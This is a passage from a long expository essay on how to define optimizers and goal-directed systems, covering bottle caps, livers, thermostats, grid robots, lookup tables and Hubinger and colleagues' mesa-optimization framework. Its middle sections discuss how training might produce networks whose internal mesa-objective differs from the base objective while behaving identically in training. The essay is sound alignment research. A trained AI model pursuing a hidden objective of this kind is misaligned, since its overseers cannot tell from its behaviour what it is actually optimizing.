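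Yudkowsky's requirement that talk of optimization must improve predictions excludes the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" already predicts what the cap does. Filan accepted this result but was uncomfortable with the reasoning. A chess program might search for good moves but have a bug that makes it mishandle certain endgames. These mistakes are easy to predict from the code, but not from the assumption that the program tries to win. Filan thought that systems like this should surely still count as optimizers, even if reading their code is a better way to predict their behavior.

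Flint excluded the cap for a different reason. The target set and the basin both consist of the arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, so the system stays where it started. If someone moves a water molecule outside, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

One reader answered that Flint had chosen this basin himself and could have included every position of the water, inside or outside the bottle. The reader then imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Every molecule in the room eventually hits the cap and passes through, so all the water ends up in the bottle. This is an optimizing system with the larger basin but not with Flint's smaller one, although the water moves in the same way. A bottle with an ordinary cap is not an optimizing system with either basin. The reader suggested that the basin should always be larger than the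 target set, so that the system's behavior determines whether it counts as optimizing.

A real cap could not do this without a power supply, because doing so would violate the second law of thermodynamics. But Flint accepted a more realistic device as an optimizing system, a container that evaporates water poured anywhere into it and condenses the water in the middle. He said that, like a ball rolling downhill, it has nothing resembling agency. Even an ordinary cap qualifies if the target is its original shape, since, as another commenter noted, it returns to that shape after someone bends it slightly.

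### A liver

Filan's other counterexample was his own liver, which is too complicated to dismiss as a rigid object. Without it he would die and stop earning money. If the rest of his body stayed the same, it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. A test that compares the liver's presence with its absence would therefore count it as an optimizer of his bank balance. The proposal to test an object by adding it to an environment gives the same result, because giving a working liver to someone who lacks one lets that person earn money again.

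Filan preferred to say that his liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, though he thought this described its behavior less precisely. He later added that a liver clearly is an optimizer in some sense, since it helps keep conditions in the body steady. He objected only to saying that it optimizes his income.

Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system. As with the tree, he declined to pick out one part as the optimizer. One can also apply his definition to a smaller system made up of the liver and the blood flowing through it. The target of that system is a certain blood chemistry and doesn't involve money.

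Comparing what happens with and without a part gives every indispensable part credit for whatever the whole system achieves. Filan's example would work equally well with his heart or lungs in place of his liver. Finding out which outcome a part works towards requires separating outcomes that normally occur together.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day as the light changes, which probably helps them avoid predators. Experimenters can use artificial lights to separate changes in light from predator avoidance, and show that the plankton respond to light. The same reasoning applies to the liver. If someone offered to pay Filan for having more toxins in his blood, his liver would still remove them.

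A commenter proposed calling caps and livers "downstream" from optimizers instead, meaning that an optimizer produced them. Filan objected that if the definition still compared the world with and without the object, the Earth's crust would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. The commenter then added that the optimizer must be among the object's causes. This condition excludes the crust, but it describes an object's history and doesn't explain what makes the original process an optimizer.

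### A ball in a bowl and a metal bar

Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and a ball in a bowl behaves the same way. One of his readers asked about an insulated metal bar with one half at 80°C and the other at 20°C. Heat flows until the whole bar is at 50°C. The target set contains the states in which the temperature is uniform, and the basin contains every temperature distribution that doesn't vaporize the bar. The bar even withstands some damage better than an AI system does, because it still conducts heat after losing a small piece, while removing a small piece of a computer could disable the AI.

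The reader worried about applying the definition to trained networks. If researchers found that a network keeps the average size of its parameters within a range, they could not use the definition to judge whether this was any more worrying than a bar reaching an even temperature.

Flint's discussion of the universe suggests one way to exclude the bar. The universe is becoming more disordered, but nearly all possible arrangements of matter are close to maximum disorder. The target set is therefore almost as large as the basin, which makes the universe at best an extremely weak optimizing system. Similarly, almost all the ways the bar's atoms could share a given amount of energy give a nearly uniform temperature. But the reader preferred to count large-scale states, such as temperature distributions, because people care about these, and only a tiny minority of temperature distributions are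 uniform. Counting detailed arrangements would also exclude the ball, because friction produces heat.

Philosophers of biology had faced the same problem when they tried to define goal-directed behavior. Lee and McShea (2020) call it "overbreadth" in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Many accounts rely on two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting positions or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range. A ball in a bowl reaches the bottom from any side and returns after a push, so it seems to have both properties.

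Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, added a condition to exclude the ball, which was that the variables controlling the process must be able to vary independently. In a round bowl, gravity pulls a ball of mass m back along the surface with a force of

F = mg sin θ

where g is the strength of gravity and θ is the ball's angle from the bottom. Once the ball is in a certain position, the laws of physics fix the force that returns it. Nagel's example of a goal-directed process was the body's regulation of the water in its blood. A given excess of water is physically compatible with kidneys that remove a lot of water, a little or none, and a healthy body has to coordinate the two.

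The metal bar fails Nagel's test because temperature differences determine the flow of heat. The square-root program passes because someone with a debugger can change the slope without changing the estimate.

Okasha calls the condition "somewhat obscure". It is also hard to decide what to hold constant when applying it. Tilting the bowl changes the force on a ball at the same spot, so the force and the position can vary independently. And in a healthy body, if all other conditions stay the same, the amount of water in the blood may well determine what the kidneys do. A defender of Nagel can reply that the kidneys are a separate part that could fail while everything else stays the same, whereas the ball has no such part. This fits Lee and McShea's explanation that Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to each other. They therefore class his theory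 as mechanistic, although Okasha describes Nagel as looking for a purely behavioral definition.

### A thermostat

A thermostat has a set point, such as 20°C, and a sensor that measures the room's temperature. It turns a heater on when the room is colder than the set point and off when the room is warmer. Under Flint's definition, the thermostat, heater and room together are an optimizing system. This system also passes Nagel's test, because the room can be cold while the heater is off, for example if a wire has come loose. But the thermostat doesn't meet the search-based definition, because it compares the room's temperature with the set point and never compares possible actions with each other.

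A slightly more elaborate thermostat would meet the internal-search definition because it would search through two options. Every minute, it could calculate how warm the room would be in ten minutes with the heater on and with the heater off, and choose the option that brings the room closer to 20°C. In most rooms, it would produce nearly the same temperatures as the simple thermostat. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the simple thermostat would keep cooling a cold room, while the predictive one would leave the cooler off, as long as someone had also updated its model of the room.

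| | Ball in a bowl | Simple thermostat | Predictive thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers from a disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a separate correcting part that could fail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stores its target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compares options | No | No | Yes |

Anyone who thinks an optimizer needs more than convergence can deny that the ball is one without deciding what else an optimizer needs. They do have to decide in order to classify the thermostat, because it has a feedback mechanism and a stored target but doesn't choose between options. Okasha suggests that a system can produce goal-directed behavior by comparing its actual state with an inner state that represents the goal, and then changing the actual state. A thermostat's set point seems to be such an inner state, so a definition based on inner representation could include the thermostat and exclude the ball.

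Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, report that Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that people can sensibly describe in terms of beliefs and desires. They consider it a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the set point" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

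The set point also gives information that the results do not. If the heater is too weak to get the room above 15°C, the thermostat leaves it on all the time, as it would with any set point above 15°C. The temperature then doesn't reveal the set point, but someone can read it on the dial. Tugby calls the general difficulty the problem of failure, and takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole might be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. One could define a goal by what would happen under other conditions, such as what the cat would do if a mouse appeared or where the temperature would settle with a stronger heater. But Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions of this kind either have counterexamples or become empty.

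### Grading by the range of disturbances

One proposed fix is to grade systems by how many disturbances they withstand, as Flint does with his scale of robustness. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It and an ordinary cap both keep the water in under normal conditions, but the superintelligent cap does so in many more circumstances. For example, people can twist off an ordinary cap but could not expect to remove the superintelligent one.

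Another commenter asked how to count and weight the circumstances, since in most realistic conditions boulders outperform people at some tasks, such as staying in one place during a storm. The bar and the computer raise the same problem, because each withstands disturbances that would stop the other.

Lee and McShea developed two measures for grading goal-directedness more exactly. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how much its route lengthens as it starts farther from the goal, compared with a straight route. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and to a person following a source of heat. The results led them to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with at least two partly independent components.

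But a ball in a round bowl of thick syrup would score perfectly on both. It always moves towards the bottom by the most direct route, while bacteria wander. Lee and McShea avoid this result by applying their measures only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They set no minimum score for being goal-directed, so the measures can help compare two bacteria but don't exclude the ball. Human behavior also fits these measures poorly. People often give up or change their minds, as Okasha points out, yet their deliberate actions are standard examples of purposeful behavior.

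### Comparing predictions

A falling stone clearly fails Dennett's test of whether talk of goals improves predictions. Orseau and colleagues point out that Newton's laws explain why a stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not.

They turned the idea into a calculation. A "device" is a system described directly by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" is one described by what it tries to achieve. Each possible description gives some probability to the behavior that someone observes. Let D be the weighted average of these probabilities for the device descriptions and A the average for the agent descriptions. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

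P(agent) = A / (A + D)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device descriptions predicted each move from the previous move and what was in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made a wrong move.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
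| Went in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device, because a simple rule predicted its moves better than the assumption that it wanted to avoid walls.

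The same formulas apply to the trip made by the two grid robots. If the possible goals are the four corners and the robot starts out facing right, the odds are about five to one that it is an agent, even if it is the table robot. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result. They discuss the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and note that this network can play well without looking ahead through possible moves. Describing the network mechanically takes a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. Under their test, a system can therefore be an agent without searching.

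The result can depend heavily on which descriptions are included. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When agents could have only one goal, the odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the odds favoured the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one.

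Including every computable device description causes a different problem. One of these descriptions is a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so adding an agent's goal to this program describes that agent as a device. The program adds a fixed length to the description, so the odds in favor of "agent" stay below a fixed limit however long someone watches.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) presents this dependence as a general problem. One could describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We can reject such descriptions as useless only relative to a reference frame, which is arbitrary in nearly all cases according to the paper. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the triangle going in circles, since any reasonable set of descriptions would include a short rule for that. But it fits the thermostat, where a small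 change in the assumptions could reverse the result. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective and expect it to depend on the observer's background knowledge.

Comparing predictions therefore excludes the cap and usually the ball. The liver is a less clear case, because Filan admitted that his preferred description of it was the less precise one. The comparison also doesn't answer his objection that a buggy optimizer may be easier to predict from its code.

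### Looking at the mechanism

Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm a system runs. His example was gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the direction reversed. He could tell it was an optimization algorithm because each step improves its objective a little.

Okasha reaches a similar conclusion about biology. A system's behavior is usually consistent with many goals, so he thinks it is better to appeal directly to internal factors. He describes *Portia* spiders, which take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments showed that the spiders choose their direction from moment to moment with a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they appear to plan the route in advance.

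A definition based on mechanism can distinguish a liver's function from its effect on its owner's bank balance, and a bottle cap from the person who designed it. But it could miss some of the systems that outcome-based definitions were meant to cover, since a system that fails a test of mechanism could still steer the world into a dangerous state.

Filan's reason for including gradient ascent, that it makes steady progress on an objective, is also incomplete, because a ball in syrup steadily gets lower too. The gradient ascent program contains a formula for its objective and uses it to calculate each step, whereas nothing in the ball represents height. A definition based on mechanism must therefore specify what counts as representing an objective and what the system has to do with that representation. The second requirement matters because a thermostat uses its set point to correct the temperature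 without evaluating alternatives.

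## The internal-search definition and why training might produce search

Both the simple and the predictive thermostat store a target temperature, but only the predictive one compares actions. Under the search-based definition that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, this comparison is what makes a system an optimizer. The options can be outputs, plans, policies or strategies, and the objective that scores them must be "explicitly represented within the system". The definition has four parts:

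| | Predictive thermostat | Search robot | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Space of options** | Heater on or heater off | Routes across the map | Settings of the parameters |
| **Represented objective** | Be close to 20°C | Reach the marked square in few moves | The programmers' scoring formula |
| **Scoring** | Predict the temperature under each option | Check whether the listed squares include the goal | Work out which small changes improve the score |
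| **Selection** | Take the option with the better prediction | Take the first route that arrives | Make those changes and repeat |

Hubinger and colleagues classify a system as an optimizer by the algorithm it physically runs, not by its input-output behavior. The search robot on the grid is therefore an optimizer and the table robot is not. A high bit score or a high probability of agency is at most evidence that a system searches.

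The optimizer is the whole network, not a separate agent inside it. One example is TreeQN, a network with a built-in search over predicted future states. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an ordinary network learning a similar procedure during training. They also posted this part of their argument online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where a reader objected that a network might use the same search machinery to predict other agents and to make its own plans. The reader thought such a network contains an optimizer but isn't one.

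### Mesa-objective and behavioral objective

The base objective is the criterion that training uses to choose a network. If the network is a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues relate the two as follows:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters, π is a policy, E is the expected value, and "argmax" means the choice that makes the expression largest. The network picks the policy π_θ that does best on its mesa-objective, O_mesa. Training then picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective, O_base. The equations are a simplification in which both choices are perfect. The base objective scores only the policy, so two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they have the same policy.

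Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If the reward depends on the lamp, a network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will behave identically throughout training.

A system's behavioral objective is the objective it appears to pursue. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring objectives from behavior, would recover. Every system has a behavioral objective, even if it is only the trivial one of doing whatever the system does. A brick has one in this sense, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't choose between options.

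A system can also have an informative behavioral objective without a mesa-objective. On AXRP in 2021, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. They clearly behaved as if they were trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they mostly used many rules of thumb, which training had selected because they led to wins, and had no very coherent internal objective. He warned that an agent is not necessarily trying to win just because its training rewarded winning and it plays as if it were.

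### Search in diverse environments

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect that training might produce search. One is that search copes well with varied situations. They start from the hypothesis that reaching a given standard on a task takes a minimum amount of optimization power, which they measure by how many times a process halves the space of possible policies. Training can supply this optimization in advance by fitting rules of thumb, or the trained network can supply it by searching when it runs. Rules of thumb have to work in every situation, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

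Their toy model describes an environment with N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy:

x\* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], where f(x) ≤ P

- P is the total optimization power of training, in bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the trained network applies to each instance by searching.
- f(x) is how much of P it takes to produce a network that can do x bits of search.
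- x\* is the value of x that gives the most optimization power per instance.

The rest of training's power, P − f(x), goes into tuning the policy directly. This power is divided among all N instances, but the network can apply all x bits of search to each instance it faces.

Suppose P = 1000 and f(x) = x². One more bit of search then reduces the tuning of each instance by about 2x/N bits. More search is worthwhile until this loss reaches one bit, at x = N/2, provided that training has enough power to produce that much search.

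| N | Best x | Bits per instance from training | Total bits | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 10 instances, search adds only 2.5 bits to what tuning alone would achieve. With 100 instances, x = N/2 would be 50, but that much search would take 2,500 bits, which is more than P. The best x is therefore the largest that satisfies f(x) ≤ P, which is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. All the optimization power then comes from run time, as it does for any N above about 63.

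### What the toy model assumes

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important is that no two instances can share a policy. A reader pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. If one policy suits all 100 instances, they should count as a single instance in Hubinger and colleagues' model, and training again supplies nearly all the optimization.

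Another assumption is that f(x) doesn't depend on N, because search is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. One reader called this "blatantly false" because efficient search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way streets is hard in general but easy if the streets form no loops. Hubinger or one of his co-authors conceded that f(x) will vary, but suspected that environments differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to optimize in them. The reader had the opposite intuition.

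This disagreement affects the result. If the cost is Nx²/10 instead, it still equals x² when N is 10. When N rises to 100, the best x stays at 5, and training supplies 7.5 of the 12.5 bits. A limit on computing power has a similar effect. If a network has time for only 3 bits of search, training supplies 9.9 of the 12.9 bits at N = 100, even with the original cost.

The units are also uncertain. A reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space, and the reply gave a version of Yudkowsky's measure, based on the share of all parameter settings that score at least as well as the one training found. There are infinitely many possible settings, so this share depends on how one chooses to weight them. The model also treats a bit of tuning and a bit of search as equally useful.

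Besides the model, Hubinger and colleagues pointed to Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs in 2019 used a search procedure that programmers had built in. A commenter replied that search works in new situations only if the system can identify its options, predict their consequences and evaluate those consequences. AlphaZero, which plays all three games, had a perfect simulator because its programmers gave it the rules. A network that has to learn how its world works may base its search on inaccurate predictions.

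Another commenter invented a game that seems to require search. The players take turns adding an A or a B to a string. After each turn, the hash function SHA-256 replaces the string with a random-looking one. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins. Similar strings lead to unrelated results, so rules of thumb seem useless, but a program can check all 1,024 sequences of moves. The commenter was answering someone who thought rules of thumb could achieve any level of performance. That person agreed about this game and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but did not know how to define them.

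### Search as compression

Training might also produce search because search can be a short way of describing a complicated policy. Training tends to favor simple networks because programmers sometimes penalize complexity, the number of parameters limits what a network can store, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that receives a maze and has to output a path through it. Suppose training uses only one maze, and the path passes 10,000 two-way forks. A list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that finds a path through any maze can be fairly short, and it doesn't get longer as the maze grows. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze, even though the network trained on only one. Unlike the toy model, this argument doesn't depend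 on a diverse environment.

A preference for short descriptions favors search only if the policy is complicated to write out but easy to find by search. On the 5×5 grid, "go right, then up" is shorter than any search program, so the preference favors the robot that doesn't search. A network that has to learn random labels probably can't compress them at all.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger in which languages search is simple, and whether it is simple by measures such as the size of a network's weights or its number of layers. Hubinger didn't know how hard it would be to write a search procedure in network weights. He guessed that it was not that hard, and easier in networks that can work on a plan over several steps. The compression argument is therefore stronger for a hypothetical process that looks for the shortest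 program than for gradient descent.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a network trained to predict people might learn to search, because people often optimize and the network could reuse the mechanisms it needs to reason about them for its own search. A commenter objected that a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't necessarily photosynthesize. The argument seems most plausible when the easiest way to predict someone's decision is to carry out similar reasoning, though even one of its defenders called it speculative.

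### What works against search

A penalty on running time favors rules of thumb over search, because training can work out the rules in advance, whereas search takes time on every run. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest or the shallowest possible logic circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger explained to Filan that a wide network with few layers runs quickly but has few successive steps to produce and improve options. For the same reason, search should be easier for networks that can store intermediate results and return to them later.

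Even if a searching network would get the best score, training may never find it. Gradient descent makes small changes that mostly improve the score, and half a search procedure may not improve it at all. For example, a network that has learned to list possible moves in a game but can't yet evaluate them plays no better than before.

Designers can also influence whether training produces search. They can train many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything, or build in a search procedure so that the network has less need to learn its own. They can also use a table that learns each answer separately, which Hubinger and colleagues say will never be a mesa-optimizer.

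In 2019, Hubinger and his coauthors expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Two years later, Hubinger told Filan that he had no idea how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, but guessed that most were not.

### What "explicitly represented" requires

To tell whether a network is a mesa-optimizer, researchers have to recognize an objective inside it. Filan illustrated the difficulty with a badly written maze program. It stores the length of a path as "my_utility" and passes this to a procedure called "my_maximizer", which actually finds the minimum. The program therefore finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger answered that its mesa-objective is the negative of "my_utility". This makes sense if representing an objective depends on how the program uses a quantity to select an output, whatever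 the quantity's label.

The program that finds the square root of two stores a formula for the slope, 4x(x² − 2), but never calculates the objective, (x² − 2)², so it never scores a guess. Since Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, "explicitly represented" must cover cases like this, where one can work out the objective from what the program stores. They do not say how indirect the representation can be.

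A network's objective may also be mixed up with everything else it has learned. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* criticizes the idea that a network would have an "optimization module" clearly distinguishable from the rest. A reader commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made the related point that people are often unsure what they want and change their minds about it. If trained networks are like people in this way, they might be very capable without having a single mesa-objective.

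### Whether a one-step solver searches

The program that uses algebra to minimize x² − 6x + 10 was a problem for Flint's definition because it has no running estimate. It is also a hard case for the search-based definition, because it represents its objective and returns the best of infinitely many numbers without trying any of them.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski, whom Filan credited with the bottle cap example, calls search "an incredibly ambiguous concept". He describes a continuum from brute force to memorized answers, which this small problem can illustrate:

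| Method | How it finds the minimum |
|---|---|
| Brute force | Calculates x² − 6x + 10 for every whole number from 0 to 10 and picks the lowest |
| Binary search | Checks the slope in the middle of the range, discards the half that slopes upward from there, and repeats |
| Newton's method | Divides the slope by its rate of change and subtracts the result from the guess |
| Algebra | Solves 2x − 6 = 0 |
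| Lookup table | Reads out a stored 3 |

Newton's method normally takes several steps, so it looks more like search than algebra does. Here the slope is 2x − 6 and its rate of change is 2, so the next guess is x − (2x − 6)/2, which is 3 for any value of x. Newton's method finds the answer in one step, with almost the same arithmetic as the algebra, so it would be odd if only one of the two were an optimizer.

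Demski proposed to include the whole continuum, using "mesa-controller" for a trained system that effectively steers towards an objective, with or without search. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this covers any highly competent policy. Demski then decided to exclude "totally myopic" systems, such as a program that answers each question well without steering the world towards any outcome, but he wasn't sure how to define that term.

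Demski also considers a definition that requires a represented objective but not search. A system would then qualify if it stored its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combined the two to decide what to do. The algebra program's counterpart in the real world would qualify, but a table of memorized actions would not. He thinks a successful theory might be built on this definition, though he doesn't think it covers everything people should try to prevent.

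### Selection and control

The square-root program, which uses gradient descent, keeps one current guess, works out which way it is wrong, and corrects it. A simple thermostat does the same with the temperature of a room. Neither compares a list of options, yet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer includes the program and excludes the thermostat.

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws a distinction that helps explain why. In selection, a process constructs possible answers, gets feedback on how good they are, and eventually outputs one. Bad attempts only use up computing time. In control, a system acts in the world and can't go back to try a different action. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and every turn affects which turns it can make later. The square-root program adjusts a candidate answer, so it belongs with selection, while the thermostat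 belongs with control because it changes the room itself.

Optimization is also easier to measure in selection, because the space and the objective are given and one can compare the output with a randomly chosen element. In control, someone has to choose a baseline, as with the robots on the grid, and often has to guess the objective.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by selecting among simulated continuations. Demski describes this as the best known way to build powerful controllers. People also use selection to design controllers, as when they train a robot's network in a simulator. Searching efficiently also requires deciding which option to evaluate next, which is a control problem because each evaluation uses computing time.

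Demski had trouble finding an exact boundary between selection and control. Perfect feedback is not enough for selection, because a thermostat with a perfect sensor is still a controller. Demski also didn't think control requires earlier choices to change later options. Someone who repeatedly chooses between slot machines with fixed odds always has the same options, but he calls this control because each pull wins or loses real money. He came closest with the idea that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every result along the way matters in control. He thought natural selection was a counterexample, because it is clearly selection even though every generation has to survive.

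Demski's main objection to the search-based definition is that it leaves out powerful controllers. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent search. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. It would represent an objective and reason about how to achieve it, but under that definition it would have no mesa-objective because it doesn't search. In the discussion below the post, he added that such a system could be simple, so a preference for simplicity might favor it as well. It would also use little computing time, so a penalty on running time might not prevent it.

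One of Hubinger's co-authors endorsed the distinction in a comment, but preferred to treat selection and control as two ways of analyzing a system, with the mesa-objective belonging to the selection view and the behavioral objective to the control view. The co-author had focused on selection because a system that selects should still choose outputs that score well on its objective on very unfamiliar inputs, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and thought a system might behave coherently in a very wide range of situations without selection. The co-author would have liked a definition based on behavior alone, because behavior does the damage, but the team had not been able to find one.

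## Reaching goals without search: lookup tables and amortized policies

The table robot from the 5×5 grid meets Flint's definition without any search, so it fills one of the two mixed cells in the table of four combinations. Each of the robot's 24 entries records one of four moves, which takes two bits, so all 24 take up only 48 bits. But this robot has only one goal and no walls to deal with, and a table grows quickly when more things can vary.

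### How fast a table grows

If the goal can be on any square, the robot needs 600 entries, like the robot with the beacon sensor, and these still fit in 150 bytes. If walls can also block the way, the table needs up to 600 entries for each possible pattern of walls. A 5×5 grid has 40 edges between neighboring squares, and each edge either has a wall or doesn't, so there are 2⁴⁰ patterns, about 1.1 trillion.

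| What can vary | Entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 24 | 6 bytes |
| The start and the goal | 600 | 150 bytes |
| The start, the goal and the walls | Up to 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 165 terabytes |
| The same on a 6×6 grid | Up to 1.5 × 10²¹ | 363 million terabytes |

The last two rows are upper limits because some patterns cut the robot off from the goal, so no move helps. A program that searches for a route needs only a few hundred bytes and works on both grids. Each extra edge adds one bit to the map the program reads but doubles the size of the table.

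Chess programmers have built very large tables of this sort, called endgame tablebases. Each one covers every position with a given small set of pieces, up to seven in the largest. For each position, it records who wins with perfect play and in how many moves. Programmers calculate the entries before any game starts by working backwards from checkmate.

A program with a tablebase may still compare options, because the entries are results rather than moves. It can look up the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result. A grid robot could similarly use a table of distances to the goal, looking up the neighboring squares and moving to the one with the smallest distance. This robot arguably meets the search-based definition, since it scores up to four options and takes the best, although someone did all the planning in advance. If its owner replaces each distance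 with the move the robot would have chosen, the robot behaves exactly as before but no longer compares options.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an enormous table to argue that behavior alone doesn't show whether something is intelligent. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of possible conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many of them in an hour. A large and clever team of programmers records in the table every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

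When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It responds sensibly to anything, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

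Block's string-searching machine matches the conversation so far against a stored list. It has no objective for scoring replies, so it doesn't search in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues meant. If retrieving a stored entry counted as search in that sense, every lookup table would be an optimizer.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is enough for his purpose, but it is little help in finding out what is inside a real network, whose limited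 size is evidence about how it works.

Block also considered saving the behavioral definition by requiring the system to produce sensible replies without an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. He answered that anyone who adds this condition has already given up on judging by behavior, since the condition is about internal processing. The same applies to the grid. An argument that a robot isn't using a lookup table needs both a fact about its behavior, such as that it finds its way through any pattern of walls, and a fact about its internals, such as that its program is 500 bytes long.

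Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argued against Block that the lookup-table machine's linguistic behavior, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A similar claim about robots would be that a robot controlled by a table will always eventually reveal this in its behavior, for example when someone puts a wall where the table has no entries. That seems right for any table that people could build, but it is harder to defend for a table stipulated to cover everything anyone could type in the time allowed.

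The researcher Scott Garrabrant conjectured that a table that behaves like an agent must have an optimizer in its history. The programmers' long labor fits this conjecture, although Block thought it logically possible for the recordings to arise by themselves.

### Ruling out a table by its size

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns the point about size into a calculation. Suppose that a box contains a program of known length, and someone tests it on N different inputs. A program that computes a function stays the same length however large N is. A table has to store N inputs and N outputs, so even with the best possible code for its entries its length in bits is at least

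L = 2N × H

Here H is the entropy of the entries, which is the average number of bits per entry when the most common entries get the shortest codes. If all the entries are different, H is log₂(2N). For a program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, 413 correct answers are then enough to rule out a table, because the table would need 826 × log₂ 826, or about 8,004 bits. Harwood notes that the program may still compute a different function that gives the same answers on the inputs tested.

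Harwood's formula assumes that the table stores its inputs. The grid robot's table doesn't, because the robot uses the number of its square to find the right entry. The formula gives a minimum of about 174 bits for this table, which takes up only 48. A commenter raised the related problem that a program can calculate a position in the table from the input, so different inputs may share an entry. The commenter suggested counting distinct outputs instead. Harwood agreed that this count is the right one for ruling out a table anywhere in a program, but it is of little use for a robot with only four possible moves.

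A cruder version of the argument still works for the grid with walls. If a 500-byte program gives a correct move in 10,000 varied situations, and all four moves are equally common, it can't be storing those moves one by one, because they would take up 20,000 bits and the program has only 4,000.

Most real programs mix tables with calculation. Harwood's example is a program that squares the last digit of a number, which could work out the digit and then look up its square in a ten-entry table. Harwood counts this as computing the function, because it works for every number and the first step captures something important about the problem. Another commenter doubted that "table or not" matters much and thought it almost always more useful to know which algorithm a program runs. This is a good objection for anyone looking for optimizers, because a program that isn't a table may not be a search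 program either.

### A small program that does not search

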